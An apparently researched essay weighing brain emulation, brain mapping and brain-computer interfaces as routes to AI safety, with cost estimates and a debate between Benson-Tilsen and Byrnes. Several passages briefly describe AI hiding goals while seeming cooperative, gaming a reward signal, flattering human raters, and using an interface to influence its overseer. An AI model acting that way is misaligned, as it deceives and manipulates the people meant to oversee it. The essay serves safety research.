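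These estimates are for hardware much like today's. Chips designed for simulating brains could be faster and cheaper, and superintelligent AI might be good at designing them. Djbinder also expects that engineers could train smaller neural networks to imitate an emulation's behaviour over a few seconds. It is less clear whether such a network could reproduce how someone's beliefs and memories change over months. Training it to do so might require running the original emulation for months or years to produce data, which would raise serious moral problems if the emulation were conscious.

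Cost matters less if people need only a few emulations, for something no AI can do. About 20 could run on 1% of the AI chips that djbinder expects to exist at the end of 2026. That would be enough for a committee of advisers, but not for a research programme that competes with AI.

### What $100 million would achieve

djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about one day in expectation, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. By this estimate, there is little basis today for the fear that decided the matter in 2011, which was that emulation research would hasten AGI.

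This figure deserves caution. It comes from an appendix, and djbinder says in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that the appendices are less polished than the main text and that Claude wrote most of them. An average can also hide a rare disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also averages about one day, and a cautious donor might not consider that risk negligible.

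The benefits are also small. Unless governments agree to halt AI development, djbinder sees no way for emulations to matter, because better and cheaper AIs would do the work instead. A moratorium might give people time to build and use emulations, but it could collapse before the emulations were ready. Money spent now would help by getting them ready slightly sooner.

Djbinder estimates that a $100 million donation would shorten the later work by at most 0.3 months. Having more time before AGI doesn't raise that estimate much. If AGI is three years away, the whole field might shorten the later work by half a month, and the donation would have paid for half of the research. If AGI is 20 years away, the field might save three months, but the donation would have paid for about 3% of the research.

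To find out what 0.3 months is worth, suppose that a moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in every month, and that emulations take T months to build. Finishing Δ months earlier makes a difference only if the collapse falls within those Δ months. The probability of that is roughly

V ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

Building emulations sooner helps little if the moratorium is so fragile that it would collapse before they were ready anyway, or so stable that they would be ready in time regardless. V is largest when the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the emulations take to build (h = 1/T), where it equals Δ / (2.718 × T). With 12 months to build and 0.3 months saved, this is about 0.9%. The two durations are unlikely to match so closely, so djbinder uses 0.3% as the reduction in the risk that the moratorium collapses too soon.

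Two more guesses complete the calculation. Djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that international politics would permit a moratorium, so there is a 1% chance that the scenario applies at all. If it does, having emulations in time is assumed to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten percentage points. The expected benefit of $100 million is then

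0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The answer depends heavily on the guesses.

| Chance emulations are useful | Chance of a moratorium | Reduction in risk of early collapse | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.9% | 13.5 |

Only the first row is djbinder's. Someone who believes in emulation and is fairly hopeful about international agreements can reach a figure 15 times higher without changing anything else, or 45 times higher by also assuming ideal timing. None of these guesses is well supported, so we can't use the calculation to decide whether emulation deserves money, though it shows how many unlikely things must all go right.

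The size of the grant matters too. Djbinder expects $10 million to save half as much time as $100 million, which makes it five times as cost-effective, at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Because the field is small and training more people takes years, $1 billion would save only half a month, or 0.05 basis points per billion. The memo concludes that $10 million might be a reasonable use of safety money, while $1 billion would be a poor one.

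Supporters of a pause could object that the twelve-month schedule assumes that AGI already exists and is helping. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, people would have to build emulations without that help over decades, and early spending could save far more than a week or two. This would improve the case only modestly, because the maximum value of V depends on the time saved as a fraction of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that emulation then took 20 years and $100 million saved one of those years. The maximum would be 1 / (2.718 × 20), or about 1.8%, which is only twice the figure for the twelve-month schedule. Reaching it would also require a moratorium that lasts about 20 years on average.

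### The danger of getting halfway

Djbinder thinks a push for emulation would achieve too little to matter. Benson-Tilsen also advises against emulation research, but on the grounds that any project capable of succeeding would do harm long before it succeeded.

The argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* depends on the idea of a partial brain emulation, which reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful but not a whole person. It doesn't have to speak or think, and a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. Benson-Tilsen also uses the term loosely to include the methods for making partial emulations. Some parts of the brain are much harder to reach than others, and the processes inside a neuron run on very different timescales, so researchers will solve some of the problems years before the rest. In the meantime, AI developers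 can use whatever works, even if it isn't human. For example, someone could copy a simulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other network.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be "quite bad", but that solving nearly all of them would be wonderful. Most projects that make progress will stop in the 5% to 95% range.

Machine learning makes matters worse because scientists can't measure everything in a human brain, so they will be tempted to train the missing parts of a model until the whole works. Lappalainen and colleagues found the unknown numbers in their fly model this way, and Dalrymple's 2023 plan also relied on AI to fill gaps. But it is easier to find a learning rule that works than to find the one people have, so each gap filled this way makes the model more capable without making it much more human.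 Benson-Tilsen imagines a copy that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect.

This part of the argument is persuasive even to someone who doubts that AI companies would want pieces of a brain. Emulations were supposed to be safe because they were copied from a brain, but the quickest ways to build one replace copying with training. Lo-fi emulation does this the most.

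Benson-Tilsen considers several ways around the problem. A single well-funded project might do all the work in secret, but it would have to be very large and stay secret for many years. Researchers might try to copy a brain without understanding it, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of cortex. They might also leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn and reproduce only the fast electrical signals. This would keep the brain's learning methods away from AI developers, but the result would be a person who could not form lasting memories.

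One reader, who expected such short-lived copies soon, thought they might still be useful because many copies could each think briefly about part of a question and pass their answers on to others. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any workable arrangement of 30-second humans could save the world within five years, and how a 30-second human would be better than a modern AI. The second question is hard to answer because language models already do this kind of work and cost far less to run.

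### Is this the same argument as in 2011?

Benson-Tilsen's argument resembles the Singularity Institute group's belief that brain research would yield neuromorphic AI before an emulation, but the history of deep learning is weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's version. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI seems to have taken few ideas from neuroscience, and explains that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much. Ordinary brain research is fairly unlikely to produce a dangerous partial emulation soon, but a project aimed at a complete human emulation cannot succeed without first working out how to reproduce the brain's most powerful parts.

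The argument is more careful than the 2011 one but harder to check. If leaks begin only when a project is close to success, their absence so far isn't evidence either way. Better evidence may come from companies deliberately trying to use the brain's methods. Benson-Tilsen points to Flourish, which has raised $500 million and where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and to Astera Neuro, a group with similar plans and funding. If they find nothing in the brain that improves on existing AI, an emulation project is less likely to find such an improvement by accident.

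One commenter thought the danger hardly mattered, because AI companies were already improving their systems without any trouble and would build superintelligence whatever happened in neuroscience, unless governments stopped them. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something important that AI cannot, since otherwise there is little reason to make the emulation. The project must therefore at some point put that ability into a computer, where developers can take it.

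The reply works well against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who want a trustworthy adviser or a specimen of human values, because a mind can be valuable for its character even if AI is better at everything. The second group has to answer djbinder instead, and explain why an emulated adviser would be worth $350 million a year when living advisers are available.

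The same commenter proposed starting with flies and mice and moving on to primates. Researchers could compare each copy with the original animal to see whether they were making progress, which is hard to do in most work on AI alignment. The commenter also doubted that a detailed scan would reveal how intelligence works, because engineers can already see every activation in a language model and still have no theory of it. Benson-Tilsen answered that nobody needs a theory to enlarge a simulated cortex and train it. Deep learning supports this answer, since engineers have made very capable networks that they don't understand. It is still uncertain whether engineers would find a simulated cortex worth the trouble, because by djbinder's estimates, simulated brains use far more computing power than language models for the same amount of thinking.

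Benson-Tilsen allows for several exceptions. Copying only the brain's electrical activity might be easy and useful. Mapping connections might do more good than harm if nobody tries to work out how the brain learns. Benson-Tilsen believes this only "a little bit", but a commenter, apparently Byrnes, defended it at length while accepting the main point about full emulation. And if a company such as Flourish had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI, an emulation project would reveal little more that was dangerous and might as well try to finish first. Benson-Tilsen also admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and to having formed most of these opinions recently.

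The two assessments are compatible. A $100 million programme would most likely advance human emulation only slightly, doing little good and little harm. If it unexpectedly made great progress, partial emulations would come before a whole one, so the harm would start before the benefit. A donor would have to believe both that the programme could finish and that others would not get its partial results. On present evidence, those assumptions are too doubtful to justify a large share of safety money, particularly when AGI may be only a few years away.

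The case for small experiments is better, as it was for the worm in the 2010s. The second-place proposal at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop was to find the simplest set of neurons that can hold a memory, upload it and check that the memory survived. The group thought it might produce a proof of concept within a year for $550,000 to about $1 million, and the workshop gave it $2,000 to write a detailed plan. Even this experiment would not be entirely safe by Benson-Tilsen's standards, since an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over time already counts as a partial emulation. But it would address the biggest scientific gap, learning, in a system far too small to be dangerous by itself.

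## Is there a better case for brain maps or brain-computer interfaces?

The Singularity Institute's group treated all knowledge of the brain alike, and thought that more of it would bring dangerous AI closer. Steven Byrnes distinguishes two kinds. Knowing how the brain learns could let people build AGI, while understanding the drives that make people care about one another might help them build a safe one. In 2023 he argued that brain maps would reveal much more about people's drives than about how they learn. He therefore wants people who are worried about AI to support brain mapping, even though he doubts that a human emulation can arrive before brain-like AI.

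### The learner and its drives

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum and parts of several deeper structures. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain, according to the summary of his framework in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome lays down most of its circuits before birth. It sends the learning subsystem signals about what is good and bad. A baby doesn't have to learn that pain is unpleasant, for instance. Byrnes thinks all human goals, including kind ones, ultimately come from these innate signals.

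There is decent evidence that the cortex is a general learner. In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, though they were arranged less neatly. The regions below the cortex look more like a collection of special-purpose parts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that most of the genetic variety among brain cell types lies there, probably in steering regions.

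Songbirds show that the division is imperfect. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and later compares its own singing with that memory, millisecond by millisecond. Its dopamine neurons fire more when the song comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. The comparison depends on cortical areas that hold the memory, so part of what the bird finds rewarding is learned. People may learn to love money or a style of music in a similar way. A map of the hypothalamus alone would miss these learned rewards, although innate drives still limit what can become rewarding.

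Byrnes wants scientists to understand the steering subsystem first and the cortex much later. If they do it the other way round, engineers will have algorithms capable of AGI, and those who want to make the AGI compassionate won't know how. He thinks neuroscience is heading for this outcome. Nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem, and the cortex is probably easier to understand because similar circuitry repeats across it.

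By contrast, Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as having a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He guesses that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers decide which groups to study first by showing what each one connects to, though it would not explain what each one does.

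### What would a map of the cortex give away?

A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned. Suppose a synapse starts with strength w₀ and experience changes it n times:

w_now = w₀ + Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_n

Each change depends on the brain's learning rule and on what was happening to the animal at the time. The map records only w_now. Without knowing the starting point or the animal's history, researchers would struggle to work back to the rule. Similarly, some companies publish the finished weights of their language models, and anyone can run them, but nobody can read the training method off the weights.

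The map would still contain clues. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined a small piece of rat hippocampus and found places where one axon made two synapses onto the same branch of a neuron. The two synapses had a shared history of signals and were nearly identical in size, which suggests that some precise rule ties a synapse's size to its activity. Byrnes accepts that maps give such indirect information, but he thinks small studies have already supplied most of it. Scientists have written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and they have gene-expression atlases and the MICrONS map. A whole-brain map would add more cortex similar to what they have already studied, along with the first complete view of the steering circuits.

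People can copy a model from its published weights and train it further without knowing how it was first trained. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the 2026 essay against emulation research, worries that AI developers could do the same with a simulated mouse cortex. Byrnes answers that simulating a brain without understanding it is hopelessly inefficient. A fast modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 game Pong quickly enough to play it, though it can easily run the game's logic. He adds that the dangerous secret is how an animal works out something new, and that a snapshot of its cortex shows only what it already knows.

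The fruit fly models are a partial answer to the Pong example, since Shiu and colleagues ran most of a fly's brain with very crude neurons and little built-in understanding. But their model could not learn, which is the ability Byrnes considers dangerous. On this evidence, he is probably right that a connectome alone would help AI developers only a little. The risk would rise if the same project also measured how synapses change, which anyone trying to build an emulation would want to do.

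Byrnes sees another possible benefit in having complete human connectomes before anyone understands the cortex. Discovering the cortex's learning algorithm might then make brain-like AI and emulation possible at almost the same time, and with very good secrecy, the discoverers might have a few years in which only emulations existed. He lists several ways this could fail. For example, engineers could replace any part they didn't understand with an artificial one, which would be good enough for an AI but not for a copy of a person, and some of a person's memories might depend on molecules that the connectome leaves out.

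### Five brains for $150 million

In 2025 Marblestone and Payne proposed a brain-mapping project for AI safety, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. A temporary nonprofit with full-time staff would map five brains and publish everything. They asked Congress for $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would run the project.

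The animals are a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies, and tree shrews are highly territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are. A circuit that appears in every species may be part of the basic mammalian design, while one that varies with social behaviour might help explain that behaviour.

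Marblestone and Payne argue that developers currently train AIs by rewarding outward behaviour, which may leave hidden goals unchanged. They compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. Mammals have several reward circuits that sometimes compete and can restrain one another, but nobody has mapped the full set in any mammal. Existing detailed maps cover pieces of cortex and leave out the deep structures that matter most here.

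The schedule is extremely ambitious. The team would release a pilot scan of about ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled. The other three species would follow in the fourth year. E11 Bio, which Payne leads, tested its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, so the project would have to scale up a thousandfold in its first year and another fiftyfold in its second.

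The proposal budgets $30 million per brain, which matches its own price forecast. If Schons is right that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions, the entire budget might not pay for one. Payne's organisation is developing the barcodes, and Marblestone co-founded the body that set up that organisation, so the optimistic forecast comes from people with a stake in the technology.

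The project would also map the cortex, and its proponents welcome some of the uses that worry Benson-Tilsen. They mention training students in "brain-inspired AI engineering" and planning neuromorphic spin-offs with military and intelligence research agencies. Scanning only the deep structures would be more cautious. It would be cheaper and reveal less about the cortex, but it would cut many of the long fibres that connect the two subsystems.

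### From a circuit to a reward

To turn a brain map into a safer AI, researchers would still have to find the circuits behind a social drive, work out what they compute, express that as a reward function (the rule that sets how much reward an AI gets for what it does) and train an AI on it. The result would then have to keep working as the AI became much more capable and met situations unlike those in its training.

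Comparing species may point to the wrong circuits. If only one brain per species is mapped, a difference could be a quirk of that individual, and voles differ from mice in many ways besides monogamy. Even well-studied explanations can be wrong. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without the receptor for the hormone oxytocin still formed pairs, although researchers had thought for decades that the receptor was essential. A connectome might help researchers find the other mechanisms behind pair bonding, but only experiments on living animals can show which ones matter.

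The next difficulty is that biological rewards change with the state of the body. Engineers often give an AI the same reward for the same result every time, but water is much more rewarding to a thirsty animal. A simple model makes the reward equal to how far an action moves the body towards an ideal level h*:

r = |h* − h| − |h* − h′|

Here h is the level before the action and h′ is the level after it. If the ideal level is 10, a drink that raises an animal's level from 4 to 6 gives a reward of 2. The same drink at level 10 raises the level to 12 and gives a reward of −2. A modeller can measure water in the blood, but nobody knows what quantity the brain tracks when someone feels compassion, or whether that quantity has an ideal level.

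*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests working backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the prediction error δ described earlier, rearranging that equation gives the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

But researchers also need to know V, what the animal expected in each situation. A fully expected treat produces no prediction error, and neither does an uneventful moment when the animal expected nothing, so researchers can't distinguish them by dopamine alone. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from an animal's choices, but it works only in small, simplified settings and depends on assumptions about how rationally the animal behaves.

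Moving a drive from an animal to an AI may be harder than any of this. An animal's social circuits respond to touch, smell, faces and cries, and they shape its brain as it grows up among animals of about the same strength. A language model has none of these senses and doesn't grow up among peers. Its developers would need a reliable signal that a person was really suffering, and the AI might learn to switch the signal off without helping anyone. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges that people start wars despite having the complete set of human drives. It proposes copying only the brain's beneficial features, but this assumes that researchers can tell which circuits produce them and that those circuits still work when separated from the rest of the brain.

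The choice of animals is another problem for Byrnes's argument. He has said he seriously worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. If they do, researchers can learn how to study such drives in mice and voles, but they will need human brains to find out how the human drives work. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for complete human connectomes in the 2030s. In 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones one in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short or the technology proved difficult.

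By then AGI may already exist. Byrnes expects it to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain, and a brain-like reward function would suit such a system well. If language models become AGI first, it is much less clear where in them a vole's social instincts could be added. The plan therefore works best if AGI is brain-like and fairly distant.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* objects that people and language models can show human values more cheaply than emulations can. This objection is weaker against brain maps, because developers also need to know how to make an AI care about kindness, and mammals are the only known example of a method that works, however unreliably.

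### The wider agenda and its funders

Rewards are only part of what neuroscience might offer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* assesses eight approaches, including emulation, training AI on brain recordings, recreating the pressures under which brains evolved, and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect artificial networks.

One approach aims to copy the reliability of human and animal senses. Someone can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network classifies it as a microwave with high confidence. Training networks to resist such changes helps, but the best results on two standard sets of small images took about as much computing as training GPT-3.5, and the networks still did worse than people. The survey suggests training a "digital twin" to predict how real neurons respond to images, then studying the twin to learn what makes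 animal vision so robust. Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex is one such twin.

The survey favors approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do, but the two are hard to separate. A robot that sees reliably is safer but also more useful to an army. Byrnes complains that researchers working on powerful new kinds of AI often describe their work as improving "robustness" or "interpretability", and sincerely believe it makes AI safer. He wasn't talking about this survey, but his complaint is a good reason to examine its proposals one at a time. Borrowing methods for inspecting networks looks the safest, because it brings tools into AI without the brain's algorithms.

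Much more money is going into understanding how the brain thinks. Astera (2025), a research institute, committed at least $600 million over a decade to a programme led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. The programme mainly aims to explain perception, intelligence and conscious experience, but Astera mentions AI "naturally aligned with human cognition" as one possible result. Two months later, Astera's co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced more than $1 billion over ten years for brain-inspired AGI in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. His reasons included current AI's unsolved safety problems and its difficulty in planning far ahead and learning continuously.

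| Recipient | Money | Main aim | Is AI safety a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera's neuroscience programme | At least $600 million over ten years | Explain perception, intelligence and consciousness | As a possible benefit |
| Astera's AGI programme | Over $1 billion over ten years | Build brain-inspired AGI | Yes, with better abilities |
| Flourish | $500 million | Build brain-inspired AI that uses less power | Not in the reported plans |
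| Universities of Vermont and California San Diego | $19 million over five years | Share imaging technology with other scientists | No, the stated hope is better health |

The Flourish figures come from SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), and the university figures come from NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). Astera's two sums may overlap.

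Astera's spending is therefore poor support for Byrnes's plan, even though Astera is the only large funder here to mention safety. Its scientists are looking for the principles behind perception and thought, which Byrnes would like to leave obscure for as long as possible. Anyone will also be able to use what the programme finds, because McCaleb promises open science. He argues that distributed work is better for AGI than "locking insights away". The Foresight Institute funds neuroscience explicitly for AI safety, but on a far smaller scale.

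Governments may pay for mammalian brain maps anyway. In July 2026 a White House report recommended a "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping the connections in mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. The report cited depression, addiction and autism as medical reasons for the work. Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, feared that large programmes would displace curiosity-driven research while federal funding was already falling. Federal support is also unreliable. The Transmitter reported that several teams working to scale up mouse connectomics lost their funding in 2025 through cuts aimed at Harvard.

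A medical programme might produce a full mouse connectome without help, so it is doubtful whether a safety-minded donor should fund one. It would be better to fund a map of a prairie vole brain, or extra stains for the neuropeptides of the hypothalamus. A medical programme could easily leave these out, and they would reveal less about how the cortex learns than the rest of the plan would.

### Is a small leak an acceptable price?

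Byrnes defended connectomics in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay. He accepted the essay's main point about full emulation but thought its argument was too broad. He wanted to ask what each project would reveal and what people could do with the results.

He conceded that even his ideal connectomics project might speed up AI slightly. He thought the expected safety benefit needed to justify even a small risk of this should be "high but not infinite". Benson-Tilsen replied that AI safety researchers had often promised such benefits, with bad results, and that grantmakers had been unable to tell the good promises from the bad. Some of these projects are probably good, but grantmakers who can't identify them should fund something else.

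Byrnes considered this an overreaction. He said a bad record is a reason to examine the next argument more carefully, but not to dismiss it, just as people shouldn't dismiss every warning of disaster because earlier ones were wrong. He pointed out that a paper Benson-Tilsen had co-written on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, would fail such a strict test. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said that in hindsight publishing the paper was probably a mistake.

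Benson-Tilsen argued that shortening a 30-year pause in AI to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1-point increase in the chance of solving alignment within ten years, while apologising that these numbers might be unfair to the other side. The conclusion is surely right if a connectome would bring AGI forward by two years. Suppose each year of delay improves humanity's chances by one percentage point. Losing two years then lowers them by 2 points, twenty times the gain. But if the project brings AGI forward by only a day, which is djbinder's estimate for $100 million of emulation research, the loss is 1/365 of a point, or about 0.003, and the gain is more than thirty times larger. The dispute is therefore largely about how much a connectome would speed up AGI, and on that question Byrnes has the better evidence.

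The two also disagreed about whether AGI can be delayed for long enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks solving alignment is probably too hard for people as they are now, and would prefer to delay AGI while scientists find ways to make people more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it a lot by making researchers reluctant to share dangerous ideas. Byrnes would welcome a delay but doesn't expect it to be long enough, because basic research is very hard to police. He noted that it is still legal to do research that might lead to cheap ways of enriching uranium. More intelligent people would also be better at building dangerous AI, and those working on alignment would benefit from brain maps started decades earlier.

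Byrnes also argued for studying rewards on the grounds that developers can build a powerful learner without knowing how to give it good goals. AI companies therefore have little reason to solve that problem themselves, and solving it gives them little help in reaching AGI. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the work was probably safe, but suspected it would fail for the same reason. He argued that nobody can predict what a highly intelligent mind will end up wanting without understanding how its intelligence works, especially once it can examine and change itself. Byrnes answered that every generation hands power to the next without a guarantee of what it will want. Benson-Tilsen thought this comparison missed the difficulty, because children start out with human values and an AI does not.

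Byrnes seems right that donors should judge a connectome differently from an emulation project, but the case for mapping depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is a few years away, a new map will arrive too late to help or do much harm. If a long pause begins, the map could be valuable, but it could also give useful hints to people trying to get around the pause. The case for mapping is strongest if AGI takes decades and the steering circuits turn out to be as informative as Byrnes hopes.

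### Connecting living brains to AI

Brain-computer interfaces record signals from a living brain, and some also send signals into it. Mapping a connectome, by contrast, requires a dead brain. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast interfaces might be possible long before emulations and might help with alignment. Supporters hope that interfaces will let people keep up with AI, or give developers a better signal to train it on.

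Elon Musk has long given the first of these as a reason for his company Neuralink. The evidence so far comes from medicine. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. Software turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, using a 125,000-word vocabulary and getting about a quarter of the words wrong. The next year Nicholas Card and colleagues in California reached 97.5% accuracy with another patient, at about half that speed. These devices can transform a paralysed person's life, but both are much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 160 words a minute. Astera describes today's interfaces as working "at the periphery", passing on movement commands or simple sensations.

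Even a perfect connection would do little for someone who spends most of the day thinking. If communication takes up a fraction c of a task and an interface makes it k times faster, the whole task speeds up by

1 / (1 − c + c/k)

If someone spends a fifth of their working time communicating, an interface ten times as fast would make their work 1.22 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would make it only 1.25 times as fast. Keeping pace with AI would require improving thought itself, and no interface has done this for a healthy person. Benson-Tilsen would accept some risk from better access to the brain if interfaces could make people more intelligent, but does not see how they would.

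A more modest hope is to use brain recordings as training signals. Developers already ask people to rate an AI's answers, but a rating leaves out most of what went through the person's mind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers whether brain recordings could supply some of the rest, including the intermediate steps of a person's reasoning. Small experiments show that brain signals can be useful in training. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to treat pictures as similar when they produced similar activity in a mouse's visual cortex. This made the network harder to fool with noise or deliberate tampering. In 2017, researchers in Boston had volunteers watch a robot sort objects into two bins. When electrodes on a volunteer's scalp picked up the brain's reaction to a mistake, the robot changed its choice. The system often misread the signal, and a button would have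 been more reliable.

Neither experiment had much to do with human values. A brain recording shows someone's immediate reaction, which may be very different from what they would approve of after thinking it over. An AI trained on such reactions could learn to provoke pleasant ones, much as it can now learn to flatter people who rate its answers. Recordings also don't solve the main problem of supervising advanced AI, which is that people may not understand its work well enough to judge it. An interface that sends signals into the brain would give an AI, or whoever controlled it, a new way to influence the person meant to be in charge.

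Recordings may also reveal more than maps do. A connectome shows the cortex at a single moment, which is the main reason Byrnes considers it fairly safe to publish. An interface that followed many individual neurons for months would record the cortex as it learned. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay expected the first rough emulations to come from AI models trained on large amounts of brain activity, and pointed to the ultrasound methods of Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
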